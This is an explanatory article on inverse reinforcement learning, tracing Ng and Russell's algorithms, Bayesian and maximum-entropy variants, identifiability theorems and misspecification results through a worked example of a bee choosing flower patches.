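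Ramachandran and Amir treat sparsity as one of several assumptions, to use when it suits the problem. For goal-reaching problems, they suggest assuming that most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. They also used simulated adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, to test the assumption that neighbouring states have related rewards. In these games, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They recovered the rewards significantly better with this assumption than with general-purpose ones.

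### The score as a Bayesian estimate

Ramachandran and Amir also gave the first algorithm a statistical interpretation. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible reward before seeing any behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward after seeing the behaviour is proportional to

(probability of the behaviour, given the reward) × (prior probability of the reward)

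Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of two terms, one for how well the reward fits the behaviour and one for how plausible the reward was beforehand. Ng and Russell's score has the same form.

The penalty on absolute rewards corresponds to a Laplacian prior, under which the probability of a reward r is proportional to e^(−|r|/b). This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and a smaller b makes the peak narrower. Its logarithm is −|r|/b plus a constant, so summing the logarithms over all states gives a penalty proportional to Σ|R(s)|. A large λ expresses a strong prior belief that rewards are close to zero.

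Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem, without proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. Ramachandran and Amir model the expert as choosing actions by the softmax rule.

In the two-patch bee example, the match seems looser than this. A softmax probability can't exceed 1, so once the gap is wide, widening it further hardly improves the fit, while Ng and Russell's score keeps rising at the same rate until the rewards reach their limits. The softmax model also scores (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) equally, because all three have the same gap and the same prior probability. The linear programme scores (−1, 1) above all of them if λ is below 2.

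Choi and Kim later used a more flexible version in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), replacing the softmax probability with e^(βf), where f can be any measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour and β is a positive number. If f is the summed gap and the prior excludes rewards that break the constraints, the most probable reward is the one with Ng and Russell's highest score, with λ = 1/(βb). This makes the algorithm's assumptions explicit but doesn't justify them, because an observer still needs a reason to believe that wide gaps make behaviour more probable.

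Under the Bayesian view, an observer can also report the average reward instead of the most probable one. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average because several very different rewards may each explain the behaviour well, and the most probable one may not be representative. For example, suppose an observer of the two-patch bee initially considers all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely, then rules out those with R(A) > R(B). The remaining rewards fill a triangle and average (−1/3, 1/3), whereas Ng and Russell's answer, (−1, 1), is one of the triangle's corners.

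Choi and Kim disagree, and give an example in which five states form a chain and the agent's best policy is always to try to move right. Optimizing the average reward can lead to a different action at the left end, while optimizing the most probable reward gives the correct policy. An observer who is sure that the expert is optimal can still safely take the average, because an average of rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities also satisfies them. The problem arises only because the softmax rule gives some probability to rewards that violate them.

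### What happens when the expert makes mistakes?

The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important problem for future research. Their first algorithm can't handle even one. Suppose the three-patch bee prefers B but, out of some quirk, stays at C whenever it is there. The inequalities at B require B to be at least as good as C, and those at C require the opposite, so R(B) must equal R(C). B is then no better than the next best choice in any patch, so every gap is zero. For any λ above zero, the algorithm returns (0, 0, 0), losing the preference for B that the bee's other choices revealed.

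Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin-based methods run into trouble when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They point out that this happens often, either because people make mistakes or because the model leaves out something that people care about. They were criticising a later method, the maximum margin planning of Ratliff and colleagues, but the objection applies with more force to Ng and Russell's first algorithm, which forbids any violation of optimality. The second algorithm avoids part of the problem by letting good decisions in some states outweigh bad ones in others.

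Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on data they recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They used part of the data to infer what the drivers wanted from a route, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. The margin method's predictions shared 75.3% of their distance with the real routes. The group's own method, which assumes that better routes are more probable but not certain, scored 78.8%, and predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%. The margin method therefore improved on the fastest-route prediction by less than half as much as the group's method did.

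Ramachandran and Amir tested Ng and Russell's approach against their own Bayesian method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect experts, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and the policies substantially better. The test was somewhat unfair to Ng and Russell's method, which favours sparse rewards, because Ramachandran and Amir drew the true rewards from a normal distribution, which almost never produces a zero.

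Some behaviour looks inconsistent only because the goal keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent chasing a reward around a grid of 2,304 cells, with the reward jumping to a new place each time the agent reached it. Over the whole record, the agent leaves the same cell in different directions, and they note that the original constraints then permit at best a reward of zero. They split the record at the 48 points where the reward moved, and required the agent to be optimal only within each segment and only in the cells it visited there. The modified programme found the correct location every time, in less than half a second in total. But they gave the programme the times when the reward moved, which someone watching a real animal would have to work out from its behaviour.

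## How did they work from observed trajectories, and what did their tests show?

The two algorithms above need the expert's whole policy, including what it would do in places it never visits. Someone watching a bee has only trajectories, records of where it went and what it did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this situation more realistic in its abstract, and Ng and Russell wrote a third algorithm for it.

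The observer can't check the theorem's inequalities from trajectories alone, because each one concerns a particular state that the expert may never visit. The third algorithm therefore compares whole policies, searching for a reward function under which the expert, from its usual starting point, collects more reward than any rival policy found so far.

### From trajectories to feature totals

The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, with each weight α between −1 and 1. If a trajectory passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted total for feature φᵢ is

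φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …

The observer averages these totals over all the trajectories. If the averages are T₁, T₂, …, T_d, the estimated value of the expert's policy is

α₁T₁ + α₂T₂ + … + α_dT_d

The algorithm uses nothing else from the trajectories, so the observer can try new weights without going back to them.

In the three-patch example, the bee starts at A, flies to B and stays there. Each patch has its own feature, equal to 1 at that patch and 0 elsewhere, so the weights are the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the bee's discounted feature totals for A, B and C are 1, 9 and 0. Real trajectories end, but a 30-step trajectory contains about 96% of the discounted total.

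### Finding rivals for the expert

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out the algorithm step by step:

1. Choose a random policy and put it on a list of rivals.
2. Choose the weights that maximise the expert's total lead in value over all the rivals on the list. If a rival is ahead of the expert, its lead counts double against the total. This is a linear programme.
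3. Solve the forward problem to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add that policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the bee's random policy is to stay wherever it is. Starting from A, its totals for A, B and C are 10, 0 and 0, so the expert's lead is 9(R(B) − R(A)). The linear programme sets R(A) to −1 and R(B) to 1. Neither policy visits C, so R(C) could be anything. Suppose the solver returns 1. Flying to B and flying to C are now equally good. If the forward solver picks C, the new rival's totals are 1, 0 and 9.

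In the next round, the expert's total lead is

9(R(B) − R(A)) + 9(R(B) − R(C))

and the linear programme returns (−1, 1, −1). The best policy for this reward is to fly to B and stay there, as the expert does.

Each rival is a mistake a machine could have made under an earlier reward, and adding it to the list steers the next reward away from that mistake. But if the forward solver had picked B in the first round, the algorithm would have matched the expert's behaviour with the reward (−1, 1, 1), under which C is as good as B. The observer's conclusion about C can therefore depend on how the forward solver breaks ties.

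### The cost of each round

The observer needs a simulator to estimate the reward totals of the alternative policies, because no one has observed a bee following them. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhao (2022) explicitly states the assumption that the observer can simulate trajectories under the optimal policy or any other. Choi and Kim likewise assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities.

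In Ng and Russell's largest test, each policy required 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps, or 150,000 simulated steps. The linear programme is small by comparison, with one unknown weight per feature and one term per rival policy. The forward problem usually takes the most computation, because every round includes a complete reinforcement learning problem. Mario Martin lists this among the field's practical difficulties in his slides.

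The amount of computation grows quickly in harder settings. Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, designed a method for large continuous problems in which computing even one full policy is impractical. Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's approach to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. The forward problem is so hard in this setting that Choi and Kim had to use approximations.

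In slides, Parr calls the original trajectory algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. But its basic structure has lasted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents inverse reinforcement learning as alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy.

### When should the algorithm stop?

Arthur Fischer (2012), in a student paper called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the original procedure as continuing until the reward is "satisfying". The Gradient has it end after a large number of rounds. Choi and Kim add a test: stop when the expert and the newest policy have nearly the same value under the current reward. (Their printed formula subtracts the new policy's value from the expert's. Since the new policy is the best one for that reward, the result can't be positive except through sampling error, so they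 presumably meant the reverse.)

Even with the subtraction reversed, this test can stop the algorithm too early. In the first round of the bee example, flying to B and flying to C are both worth 8 under the reward (−1, 1, 1). The test would therefore accept a machine that flies to C, where the real bee might find nothing.

Comparing the feature totals is safer. The expert's totals are 1, 9 and 0, while the policy that flies to C has totals of 1, 0 and 9. If a machine's totals match the expert's, the two have the same value under any weights, including the expert's real ones. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to guarantee performance close to the expert's, though they did not guarantee that the method would recover the expert's reward.

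### Is a good reward the same as good performance?

A machine can do as well as the expert with the wrong reward, like the robot bee trained on (−1, 1).

A reward can also be nearly right and still lead to poor performance. Suppose the recovered reward is wrong by at most δ in each state. The value of any policy is then wrong by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

A machine might overestimate its own policy and underestimate the expert's, each by this amount, so its loss could be as large as 2δ/(1 − γ). That is 20δ if γ is 0.9 and 200δ if γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it means that keeping the reward error small doesn't guarantee good performance when the agent looks far ahead.

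A simulation in *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation for the software package econirl, shows that a large amount of behaviour can reveal little about the reward. In each of three repetitions, 500 agents moved around an 8-by-8 grid for 20 periods, making 10,000 decisions. The true reward had three weights, −0.1, 10 and 0.1, but the agents' choices identified only one combination of them. An observer could therefore get the individual weights wrong and still predict the agents' paths.

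### What Ng and Russell tested

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms in three simulated environments, one of which they used twice. The details below come from unsigned lecture slides, *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship learning*, and from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a re-implementation by the GitHub user Shaz-5.

| Environment | True reward | Information about the expert | Measure of success |
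|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 1 in the upper-right square | Its whole policy | Similarity to the true reward |
| Mountain car, goal on the hill | −1 per step until the goal | Its policy | Similarity to the true reward |
| Mountain car, goal in the valley | 1 in the goal area, 0 elsewhere | Its policy | Similarity to the true reward |
| Continuous grid | 1 in a corner region, 0 elsewhere | 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps | Agreement with the best policy, and performance |

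Ng and Russell tested the algorithms for a known policy on the 5-by-5 grid and the mountain car. They tested the trajectory algorithm only on the continuous grid, which was also the only experiment where they measured performance.

### The small grid and the penalty

In the 5-by-5 grid, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one. It can move in four directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. Each square has one unknown reward and three alternatives to the agent's move, so the algorithm has to find 25 numbers that satisfy 75 inequalities.

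The Gradient reports that the recovered reward became simpler as Ng and Russell increased λ, the penalty on large rewards. A corridor of five squares shows how this happens. The agent can move left or right, and every move succeeds. It always chooses right, and stays in the last square once it gets there. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

When we add up the gaps between the right and left moves, the values of the middle squares cancel, leaving

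2 × (value of the last square − value of the first square)

Making any of the first four squares unpleasant lowers the value of the first square and so raises the score. The effect is weaker for squares closer to the goal, because the agent reaches them later and discounting shrinks their rewards. As λ increases, the negative rewards therefore disappear one at a time, starting next to the goal:

| λ | Recovered rewards, from left to right |
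|---|---|
| Below 1.46 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1.46 to 1.62 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 to 6.88 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Above 6.88 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the algorithm recovers it exactly for any λ between 2 and 6.88.

In the 5-by-5 grid, Shaz-5 also recovered a reward close to the true one, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a detail of the original code. But the true reward was zero in every square except one, and the penalty favours rewards of that kind. The test shows that the algorithm can find a sparse reward, but gives little evidence of how well it handles rewards spread over many squares.

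### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up. It must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous.

Ng and Russell described the reward as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced Gaussian features. Each is a bell-shaped bump that peaks at one position and fades on either side. The algorithm can approximate many different curves of reward against position by changing the weights.

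In one version, the goal was at the top of the hill, and the car received a reward of −1 per step until it arrived. Fischer describes the recovered reward as very close to the true one. The algorithm has a chance of finding this reward only because reaching the goal ends the task, which keeps the reward from being constant.

In the other version, the goal was at the bottom of the valley, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and γ was 0.99. The car therefore had to stay in the valley rather than escape from it. For both versions, the results were curves of the recovered reward that could be compared with the true reward, rather than measurements of how well a car would drive after training on the recovered reward.

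The features also helped the algorithm because, according to Shaz-5, both they and the true reward depended only on the car's position. If the expert had also cared about arriving slowly, no combination of the 26 bumps could have represented that. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) later criticised Abbeel and Ng's method for assuming, unrealistically in their view, that the observer knows exactly which features matter. The objection applies equally to the mountain car test.

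### The continuous grid

In the continuous grid, the agent can be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves it 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The reward is 1 in the region where both coordinates are at least 0.8, which covers 4% of the square, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can keep collecting reward after it reaches that region. The discount factor is 0.9.

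Ng and Russell used a 15-by-15 array of two-dimensional Gaussian bumps, so the algorithm had 225 weights to choose. They then compared the best policy for the recovered reward with the best policy for the true one. According to the unsigned slides, the two policies differed in 3% to 10% of cases. For comparison, a random choice among four directions would differ from a fixed policy's choice 75% of the time.

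Ng and Russell also measured how much true reward the two policies collected and found no significant difference. This is possible because two policies can often disagree about which way to move first and still reach the goal at about the same time. For example, an agent in the lower-left corner needs to go about four moves right and four moves up, and it can make those moves in 70 different orders.

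This is the paper's strongest result for anyone who wants a machine to learn a skill from an expert, but it doesn't show how close the recovered reward was to the true one.

### Experts without quirks

The experts in all of these tests were simulated agents that acted optimally for rewards Ng and Russell had chosen, so the assumption of optimal behaviour was true by construction. They could check the algorithms' answers against these known rewards, which is a good reason to begin with artificial agents. But the tests couldn't show whether a real bee has a reward function of this kind.

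Simulated experts also provide as much data as the researcher wants. Ashwood and colleagues, who studied mice in a labyrinth, had about 200 trips. All else being equal, averages over 200 trajectories have five times as much random error as averages over 5,000.

According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem of suboptimal behaviour and noted that other useful rules for choosing a reward may exist. Fischer points out that their approach also ignores noise in the agent's decisions and in the observer's measurements of what the agent senses.

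The trajectory algorithm can tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose the bee hesitates at A for one step before flying to B, so that its totals for A and B are 1.9 and 8.1. A rival that flies straight to B is slightly better, while one that never leaves A is much worse. With both on the list, the score for any reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) is

8.1(R(B) − R(A)) − 2 × 0.9(R(B) − R(A)) = 6.3(R(B) − R(A))

The algorithm still correctly infers that the bee prefers B. But in a larger problem, many policies might send the bee straight to B and differ only in places it never visits. With five such policies on the list, the penalties add up to 9, more than 8.1, and the highest-scoring rewards make A and B equally good. So if the expert is imperfect, running the algorithm for longer can make its answer worse.

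Later researchers have tested other methods of inferring rewards on less perfect experts. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examined the effect of using a slightly wrong model of how a person makes decisions. Its simulated experts had biases such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, and were tested in grids and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. When the model of the person met certain conditions, small errors in it didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward. The same was true for a bias that the researchers derived from real human demonstrations.

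## What further evidence would identify the true reward?

Suppose frost kills patch B. The bee is at A, where it can stay or move permanently to a nest, and the observer knows from other work that each step in the nest gives a reward of −0.5. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r at every step has a total discounted value of 10r, so the nest is worth −5 when the bee arrives.

| Reward at (A, B) | Value of staying at A | Value of moving to the nest |
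|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the true reward | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 |
| (−1, 1), Ng and Russell's choice | −10 | −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5 |

After the frost, the real bee stays. An observer who relies on the reward (−1, 1) expects it to leave, although that reward explained all of the bee's earlier behavior.

The observer went wrong by measuring the nest on one scale and the patches on another. The reward (−1, 1) is the true one doubled and lowered by 1. The same change would turn the nest's −0.5 into −2, and staying would come out ahead again. Even knowing the reward up to a constant, which is the most that the theorems below provide, would leave this question open unless the observer had also inferred the nest's reward from the bee's behaviour.

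But the observer can also use the nest to measure R(A), like the spiders in the earlier example. The bee stays at A if R(A) is above −0.5, so seeing it stay rules out (−1, 1). If the observer could make the nest better or worse by known amounts, ten well-chosen trials would narrow R(A) from a range of width 2 to one of about 0.002. This works even if the bee never makes a mistake. Cao and colleagues cite a general result by Amin and Singh from 2016 that an observer can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant, if a consistent agent acts in several suitably chosen environments.

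### What one environment leaves open

Agents that follow the softmax rule reveal more. Suppose the bee follows this rule with σ = 1 and the true reward is (0, 1). It can go to the same two destinations from either patch, so the values of A and B differ only in their immediate rewards, a difference of 1. Going to B is therefore better by 0.9, and the bee chooses B 71% of the time from either patch.

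What can an observer infer from that 71%? Under the softmax rule, Q(s, a) − V(s) equals σ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Writing out Q, and letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state, gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of V, which assigns one number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its values. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, as many as there are in V. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward is also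 free in situations that the agent has no chance of reaching.

For the two-patch bee, two of the possible explanations are quite different:

- If V(B) is 1 higher than V(A), the formula gives the true reward plus a constant. The bee likes being at B.
- If V(A) = V(B) = 0, the reward is simply log π(a | s), which is −0.34 for choosing B and −1.24 for choosing A. The bee likes choosing B, and the future has no influence on it.

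Rawat and Rust use the second explanation as a warning, because the logarithm of the policy fits the behaviour perfectly whatever the agent wants.

An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on the patch can rule it out. That assumption is partly testable, since it requires the bee to choose B equally often from both patches, and a bee that dislikes flying would not. But the assumption isn't always enough to identify the reward. Suppose a bee always flies from its hive to one of several patches and then back to the hive. Adding 0.9 to the hive's reward and subtracting 1 from every patch's changes none of its choices, because the bonus at the hive exactly offsets the discounted loss one step later. An observer therefore can't tell from the bee's behaviour how much it likes the hive. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the general condition for the assumption to be enough,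 which is that no shaping term except a constant depends on the state alone.

### A second bee with a shorter life

Suppose a second bee has the same tastes but lives in a more dangerous meadow, where its chance of surviving each step is 0.5. If we interpret the discount factor γ as that chance, this bee's γ is 0.5.

Let d be the unknown difference V(B) − V(A) for the first bee. The first bee's log odds of choosing B are 0.9, and 0.9d of that comes from the future, so the immediate reward for choosing B must be higher by 0.9 − 0.9d. The second bee's values also differ by d, because V(s) is the only part of the reward formula that depends on the bee's present patch. But this bee counts the future at only 0.5d. Its log odds are therefore

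0.9 − 0.9d + 0.5d = 0.9 − 0.4d

If the bees like choosing B for its own sake, d is 0 and the second bee will choose B 71% of the time, as the first does. If they like being there, d is 1 and the second bee will choose B 62% of the time. Watching how often it chooses B would show which is true, leaving only a constant unknown.

Cao and colleagues proved this in general. Subtracting one agent's reward formula from the other's cancels the reward, which the agents share, and leaves nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward always gives another solution. If there are no other solutions, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities instead of their discount factors, provided they differ enough.

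Evidence that identifies the reward in principle can still require many observations in practice. Suppose both bees have γ = 0.9 but the second flies in a headwind, so that half its attempts to switch patches fail. This also identifies the reward in principle, but a bee that likes being at B would choose B 69% of the time, against 71% for one that likes choosing B. An observer would need about 2,900 recorded choices for that gap to be twice its standard error, compared with about 120 for the short-lived bee. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

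Observing a bee that faces a known deadline can replace observing a second bee. When a bee knows that its next choice is its last and that it will collect nothing afterwards, a bee that likes being at B has no reason to prefer either patch and chooses each half the time, while a bee that likes choosing B still chooses it 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour up to a known deadline identifies a reward that doesn't change over time.

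### Checking whether the experts differ enough

The condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a routine calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the first expert's matrix I − γP next to the second expert's, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this large matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are independent. The test for three experts uses a larger matrix with a required rank of 3n − 1, and the pattern continues for any number of experts.

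If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test depends on how much the actions differ in where they lead. The two-patch bee passes because staying and switching lead to different places. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition would let a single softmax expert reveal a reward that depends only on the state.

Some rewards can't be identified by observing any number of experts. Suppose the bee enjoys sunshine. It can't influence the weather, so a bonus for every sunny step raises the value of all its options equally and never changes its choice. Rolland and colleagues proved that whenever some part of the state evolves by itself, no collection of experts identifies the full reward, even if their environments have different weather patterns. The unidentified bonus would matter only if the bee could start choosing its weather, for instance by migrating.

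Rolland and colleagues therefore also considered a weaker goal than identifying the reward, and gave a condition under which any reward that fits two experts produces optimal behaviour in a given third environment. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns. When the transition probabilities are estimated, the rank test can give the wrong answer, because a tiny error can make redundant columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues derived a separate condition for that case.

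### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often have only one environment, so they supply the n missing numbers by assumption. In each state they choose one action, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor, and treat its reward as known. The values are then the only unknowns in the anchor actions' reward formulas, so the observer can solve for them and calculate every other reward.

A good anchor is an action with an obvious payoff. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so a reward of zero for quitting is believable.

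Suppose that a biologist reasons in the same way that a bee that stays put gets nothing, and fixes the reward for staying at zero in both patches. This is wrong, because a bee at B collects nectar there. From the 71% policy, the calculation gives V(A) = 12.4 and V(B) = 3.4, and then

- a reward of 9 for flying from A to B
- a reward of −9 for flying from B to A

This strange reward reproduces the bee's behaviour exactly, so no test of fit to that behaviour would show that it is wrong. But it predicts that the short-lived bee will choose B 99% of the time, when the true figure is 62%.

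The same wrong reward can still give some correct predictions. If the experimenter adds nectar worth a known amount at B, and nothing else changes, its prediction is correct. With the nectar added, it still differs from the true reward only by a shaping term, which doesn't affect the prediction as long as the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions remain correct in this way.

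Recent papers have made the calculation easier without making the anchor any more reliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first estimates the probability of each action, which is a standard classification problem, then finds the values by regression. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that a normalisation picks one representative from a class of rewards that all produce the same behaviour.

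### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity?

Skalse and colleagues described the whole set of remaining rewards, rather than adding assumptions until only one was left, and asked when the ambiguity matters. Possible rewards can be grouped by the data they would produce, and grouped again by the answer they give to the question at hand. If every group in the first sorting fits inside one in the second, the ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits the data gives the same answer.

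A robot that has to do well in the same meadow passes this test if it learns from a softmax bee, or from an optimal bee whose behaviour reveals all the equally good actions. The earlier question of where the optimal three-patch bee goes after the frost does not pass.

An inferred reward can fail badly in a new environment, even if it was inferred from softmax data. Suppose that flying from A has always taken the bee to B, and that the reward may depend on where the bee lands. Because the bee has never flown from A to C, the reward for doing so could be a million or minus a million. If the wind starts to carry the bee to C, the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, the old data don't constrain its average reward in the new environment. As they note, the result relies on letting rewards depend on the next state,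 so a modeller can avoid it by ruling out that dependence, if doing so is realistic.

They also examined comparisons, in which a person reports which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. This evidence is harder to get from bees. If the probability of each answer follows the softmax rule, enough comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Comparing one step with no step fixes even the constant, because it reveals whether the step is better than nothing. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal less, since they give only an order. The result therefore depends heavily on people making mistakes in the way the softmax rule describes.

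Other researchers accept that several rewards will remain and try to make reasonable predictions anyway. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) chooses a reward at the centre of the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. For the three-patch bee, this reward treats A and C alike, so it predicts that the bee will be indifferent between them after the frost. The prediction fairly reflects the observer's ignorance but isn't evidence about the bee. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in a changed environment when the observer is also unsure what the agent believes about the world.

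### Several experts, none of them optimal

The set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour is now usually called the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it both for an optimal expert and for one whose loss compared with the best policy lies within a known range. The second definition makes it possible to learn from experts who make mistakes, even without a formula for how they make them.

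In May 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extended this to the case where no demonstrator behaves optimally. The observer declares an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses by not behaving optimally. Any reward under which a demonstrator would lose more than its limit is ruled out, and the remaining rewards form the feasible set. If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never removes the true reward.

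The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route, so each performed badly, but together they covered all the portals. The researchers then measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose if the inferred reward were correct. The loss was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a single softmax-type model to all the data, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past the portals.

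They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on demonstrators that could each use one of five arithmetic tools and wrote dummy calls for the rest. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

These are good results for training a machine, but they don't show that the method found the true reward. Even a constant reward would have a loss of zero on the grid. The method avoids such answers by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, a heuristic much like Ng and Russell's. Its theorems concern recovering the set of rewards that would make the missing expert optimal, and an observer who recovers that set perfectly still faces the degeneracy Ng and Russell described. The method also needs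 the limits as input. The researchers suggest tuning them when they are unknown, but a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these methods assume something about how an agent turns its rewards into choices. If the assumption is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose two clumsy bees have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Both know that B is better, and both make the wrong choice one time in ten, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes the softmax rule with σ = 1 sees log odds of 2.2 from both. By the calculation used for the short-lived bee, d must be 0, so the identification theorem gives only one answer, that the bees get 2.2 more for choosing B than for choosing A. But 2.2 is the logarithm of 9, the odds of a correct choice, and measures only how clumsy the bees are. It would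 be the same if the nectar at B were worth 1 or 100. After ten thousand flights by each bee, the observer would know this number to within a few hundredths.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error of this kind different models can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data, so the observer finds a reward that reproduces the agent's policy under the assumed model. They then asked whether that reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, must rank all policies in the same order.

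| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | Tolerates no error | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Softmax, expecting to act optimally afterwards | Tolerates any agent that takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Tolerates only a wrong noise level |

The clumsy bees meet the condition for the softmax model, and a robot given the inferred reward goes to B. This result supports the field's move away from Ng and Russell's assumption of perfect behaviour. For Rust's version of softmax, in which the agent allows for its own future randomness, Skalse and Abate found that a wrong noise level is likewise the only error that leaves the ranking intact.

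None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because shaping is harmless only for the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and the bee's real discount factor is 0.89. The observer can add a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 at A and 0 at B to any reward that fits, without worsening the fit. But at γ = 0.89 the shaping terms no longer cancel. Each arrival at A leaves a surplus of (0.9 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10, which outweighs the nectar at B, so a bee with this reward and the real discount factor would fly to A.

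Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far a wrong assumption can move the inferred reward from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically. They could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the rewards are nearly unrelated, however small the error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities. They concluded that these results seriously challenge the use of inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want.

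This is a worst case, though, and a sensible algorithm would not add a potential of 1,000 for no reason. If the softmax bee's reward depends only on the patch, assuming γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred difference between the patches only from 1 to 1.125. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. But restrictions don't always help much. Rust's bus estimates depended heavily on the discount factor even though his cost formula was simple.

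They also object that the more reassuring 2022 study of misspecified human models, described earlier, assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measures error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. By that measure, (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) are almost the same, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. Their own measure has the opposite weakness, because it treats these two rewards as completely different even though a bee with either would be nearly indifferent between the patches.

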